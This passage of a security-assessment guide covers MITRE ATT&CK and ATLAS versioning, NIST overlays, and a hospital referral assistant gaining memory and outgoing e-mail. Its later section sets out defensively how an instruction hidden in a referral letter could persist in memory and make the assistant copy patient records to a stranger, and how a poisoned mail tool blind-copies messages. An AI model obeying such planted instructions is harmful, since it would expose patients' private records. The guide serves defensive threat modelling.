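A flaw in a specialised hospital booking tool could easily fall outside these priorities. It would have a CVE number, but a scanner that relies on the NVD's product list might not match it to the hospital's copy of the tool, and would then report no known flaws. The assessor should record which source the scanner uses and when it last ran, and subscribe to security notices from the few suppliers whose software surrounds the assistant. A bill of materials helps her find the affected component only after she has learned of the flaw elsewhere.

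### One identifier, two meanings

In April 2026, MITRE released version 19 of ATT&CK, which split the Defense Evasion tactic in two. The old definition, which CISA's *Credential Access (TA0006)* reproduces, covered both hiding from security software and disabling it. These are different problems for a defender, because an attacker who hides leaves the hospital's monitoring intact but looks like an ordinary user, while one who turns the monitoring off may leave an obvious gap in the logs.

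MITRE split the ATT&CK tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth, which covers hiding, and Defense Impairment, which covers disabling defenses. Stealth kept the old tactic's identifier, TA0005, while Defense Impairment received a new one, TA0112.

| Catalogue | Identifier | Name |
|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK 16.1, for organisations | TA0005 | Defense Evasion |
| ATT&CK since version 19, for organisations | TA0005 | Stealth |
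| ATT&CK since version 19, for organisations | TA0112 | Defense Impairment |
| ATT&CK for mobile devices | TA0030 | Defense Evasion |
| ATLAS, July 2026 | AML.TA0007, linked to TA0005 | Defense Evasion |

The July ATLAS file came out three months after the split, but its Defense Evasion tactic still links to TA0005. The link works, so a program that checks for broken links would not flag it, but it now leads to a narrower tactic called Stealth. The ATLAS definition is mostly about avoiding detection, so Stealth is still a reasonable match for the tactic, though a poor one for a technique that switches monitoring off. In MITRE's catalogue of defences, *Stealth* already gives TA0005 its new name.

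Old records cause a bigger problem. The security software company Elastic explains in *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* that each alert keeps the labels it had when it went off. A search for TA0005 can therefore return old alerts labelled Defense Evasion and new ones labelled Stealth. Suppose a hospital gets 100 Defense Evasion alerts a month, 60 about hiding and 40 about disabled security software. After the change, a chart of TA0005 falls from 100 to 60, and a manager might mistake the relabelling for a 40 per cent improvement.

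Adding TA0112 to the chart brings the total back to about 100. It may not be exactly 100 because MITRE moved a few techniques to other tactics. A chart of Stealth alone is harder to extend into the past, because somebody would have to go through the old alerts and decide which were about hiding. MITRE could have avoided the confusion by retiring TA0005 and giving both new tactics new numbers. That would have broken more links, but people would have noticed that something had changed.

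### When AI becomes SI

By contrast, NIST changed the name of its overlay project in October 2026 but not its subject. The change followed the White House's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order defines "SI" as the same technologies that US law already calls AI. Under the text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, agencies don't have to alter older documents.

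Both names will therefore stay in use. The web address of NIST's project still contains "cosais", and the January outline keeps its old title. An assessor who searches for only one name will miss documents that use the other. If the hospital had used "AI agent" as the key linking its profiles to NIST's guidance, its software might now list the guidance as missing.

An identifier with no meaning of its own, such as AML.T0086, can stay the same when a name changes. NIST AI 100-2e2025 has "AI" in its number, and a later edition might not. The hospital can give each answer on its form a plain code, such as T3 for a single agent, and store the current name separately so that it can change the name in one place.

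The meaning of SI may change. MeriTalk reports that the order gives the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition. If the new definition covered fewer systems than the old one, changing labels would no longer be enough, and someone would have to check which systems still qualified.

### Overlays that haven't appeared

In its January outline, NIST planned five reports under the number 8605.

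| Report | Subject |
|---|---|
| 8605 | Overview and method |
| 8605A | Predictive AI |
| 8605B | Generative AI |
| 8605C | Developers |
| 8605D | Agents, single and multiple |

NIST intended to publish drafts of 8605 and 8605A by the third quarter of its 2026 financial year, a quarter that ended on 30 June. The 20 October version of the project page lists neither draft, and its latest overlay text is still the January outline. NIST planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. The report on agents comes last, so the hospital may have to wait a year or more for the overlay it needs most.

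The hospital shouldn't wait for 8605D before protecting the assistant. It can keep using the overlay it wrote if the profile says that the overlay is the hospital's own work, based on the January 2026 outline. Without that note, a later reader might assume that NIST had recommended the hospital's choices. When 8605D appears, the assessor can compare it with the overlay control by control.

### Pinning a version and moving to the next

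Pinning a catalogue means recording exactly which version a profile uses and keeping that version until somebody decides to change it. For example, the referral assistant's profile would name ATLAS 2026.07. The Southampton scoring rules need a version too, because a changed rule can alter a rating even when no control has changed.

It is fairly easy to pin a profile to one version of ATT&CK. MITRE's *Version History* explains that the first part of the version number goes up with each main release, roughly every six months, and the second part with small corrections. MITRE keeps old versions of the website online, so a reader can look up what TA0005 meant when an assessor used it. However, software may not support older versions. Elastic's product offers only version 19 labels when a customer edits a rule, so a customer who wanted to stay with version 18 would have to keep the version 18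 labels elsewhere.

ATT&CK has two change logs that list the differences between versions, one for people to read and one for software to process. The raw differences can be trivial. For example, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's comparison of versions 18 and 19 lists a record in which MITRE had added a hyphen to a web address. MITRE's own notes help by separating major changes, minor changes and patches such as corrected typos.

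The notes also distinguish between revoked, deprecated and deleted entries. A revoked entry has been replaced by another, a deprecated entry has no replacement, and a deleted entry is no longer in the data. Organisations should keep deprecated entries in their own records, because MITRE sometimes restores them. In October 2026, it restored a mobile technique last seen in version 11, nine main versions earlier.

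A migration table turns the change log into instructions. The one below covers some of the changes in version 19.

| Old entry | New entry | What the assessor does |
|---|---|---|
| Default Credentials, for industrial systems | Insecure Credentials: Default Credentials | Replaces the label |
| T1562, T1562.001 and T1562.006 | T1685, Disable or Modify Tools | Replaces the labels, and keeps the old ones so that the distinction isn't lost |
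| Other sub-techniques of T1562 | New identifiers under Defense Impairment | Looks up each one |
| TA0005, Defense Evasion | Usually TA0005, Stealth, or TA0112, Defense Impairment | Reads what the attacker did and chooses |

Software can handle the first three rows. The last needs judgement, and two assessors may choose differently, so an organisation should have both sort the same sample of old records before either changes the rest. MITRE's ATLAS team has a copy of a program that imports new versions of ATT&CK, so the outdated link to TA0005 may soon be corrected.

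### The assistant gains memory and outgoing mail

Suppose the hospital now wants the referral assistant to remember how particular doctors write their letters and to e-mail the doctor once it has made a booking. The hospital has already given the assistant its own account and replaced its free-text booking notes with a fixed list.

| Profile field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Type and autonomy | Single agent, level 4 | No change |
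| Memory between sessions | None, since the notes come from a fixed list | Free text that the assistant writes and later reads |
| Tools that write or send | Creates bookings | Creates bookings and sends e-mail |
| Credentials | Its own account, with no right to send e-mail | The same account, which can also send from the hospital's address |
| Components | A mail tool that only reads | A new version of the mail tool; a memory store at the supplier |
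| Confidentiality | Moderate | High, unless the memory excludes patients in danger |
| Most harmful action | Invent bookings for many patients | Send many patients' records to a stranger |

An assessor who checked only the type, the level of autonomy and the industry would find no change and might approve both improvements.

The confidentiality entry needs the most thought. The hospital rated it moderate on condition that the assistant couldn't open the records of patients in danger. But a referral letter can contain such a patient's new address, and the assistant would now keep that address in a memory store on the supplier's computers, where the block on the patient's record doesn't apply. The original assessment missed that the assistant could already see these addresses, because it reads every letter that arrives in the inbox. The hospital should ask doctors to refer these patients by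 telephone, and check that their details don't enter the memory by another route.

The assistant's memory and outgoing mail are more dangerous together than apart. With memory alone, a stranger can plant an instruction that affects later bookings but has no easy way to get records out. With outgoing mail alone, he has to send a new hidden instruction each time he wants something. With both, he can hide an instruction in one letter to copy him in on every confirmation and include the patient's diagnoses, and the assistant may still be following it months later. If different managers approved the two features, each could reasonably think the risk was small.

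| Failure mode | ATLAS record | Effect of the change | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction stays in memory | AML.T0080 | Applies again | Let the memory hold only fixed fields |
| The assistant sends a record to a stranger | AML.T0086 | Applies again | Prevent exfiltration (SC-07(10)): send only to doctors in the hospital's directory |
| An attacker gives the assistant orders and receives the results by e-mail | AML.T0108 | New | The same limit on recipients; monitor sent mail (SI-04) |
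| The mail tool secretly copies messages to an attacker | AML.T0110.001 | New | Check the tool's origin (SR-04); compare its log with the mail server's |
| The assistant writes to the wrong doctor | None | New | Use a template without clinical details |

Secret copies of outgoing mail are a realistic concern. The MITRE record for AML.T0110.001 describes a poisoned mail tool that sends the requested message and silently adds the attacker as a blind-copy recipient. It cites a real example, postmark-mcp, and notes that installed copies can remain harmful after the package has disappeared from the public site. A filter on incoming letters wouldn't help, because the attack doesn't depend on the model following a hidden instruction.

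The hospital's deadlines for fixing faults don't suit a function that isn't in use yet. If nothing limits where the assistant can send e-mail, disclosure has feasibility 3 and impact 2, and the hospital's rule would allow three months to fix it. That was reasonable for a fault in a service that patients already depended on, but the hospital can leave this function off until the control works. It should also introduce one improvement at a time, so that if bookings go wrong it knows which one to suspect.

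With fixed fields and a template, the assistant can still remember that a doctor writes dates in the American order and tell her which clinic has the appointment. It can't remember anything the hospital didn't foresee, though the ability to do so was part of the appeal of free-text memory. The hospital could allow free text later if a clerk reviewed each new memory, but with 60 referrals a day the clerk might soon approve memories without reading them.

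### Monthly updates or a stable record

The hospital could move every profile to the new ATLAS release each month. Its assessors would have the latest descriptions of attacks, but the profiles would be hard to compare over time, because the number of applicable techniques could change due to changes at the hospital or MITRE's changes to ATLAS.

An assessor can separate the two by changing one thing at a time. Before the improvements, ten of the original 12 ATLAS records still apply to the assistant, since the fixed list of notes has dealt with AML.T0080 and AML.T0086. With unrestricted memory and outgoing mail, those two return and two more join them, which makes 14. Suppose that the 2027 edition of ATLAS contains three further records that apply. The total has then risen from 10 to 17:

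change due to the system: 14 − 10 = 4

change due to the catalogue: 17 − 14 = 3

If the assessor had updated the catalogue before the system, the split might have been different, because some of the new records may apply only to agents that send e-mail. She should therefore use the same order every year. The count also doesn't measure risk, because MITRE can raise it by dividing one technique into three, which doesn't help an attacker.

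A sensible compromise is to read new releases monthly and relabel profiles once a year. If a new technique affects the assistant, the hospital fixes the problem and adds the technique to the profile right away, noting the release it came from. On the annual date, it moves all its profiles to the same release and keeps the old copies. The assessors fill in the profiles of perhaps 20 sample systems under both releases to measure how much of any trend comes from the new labels.

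A regulator who collects profiles from many hospitals has more reason to insist on a common date, because otherwise a hospital that updates promptly could appear to have more problems than one that never updates. A single hospital can tolerate some inconsistent labels. If it learns that its mail tool is copying messages to a stranger, it should remove the tool right away, whichever version of ATLAS its profile uses.
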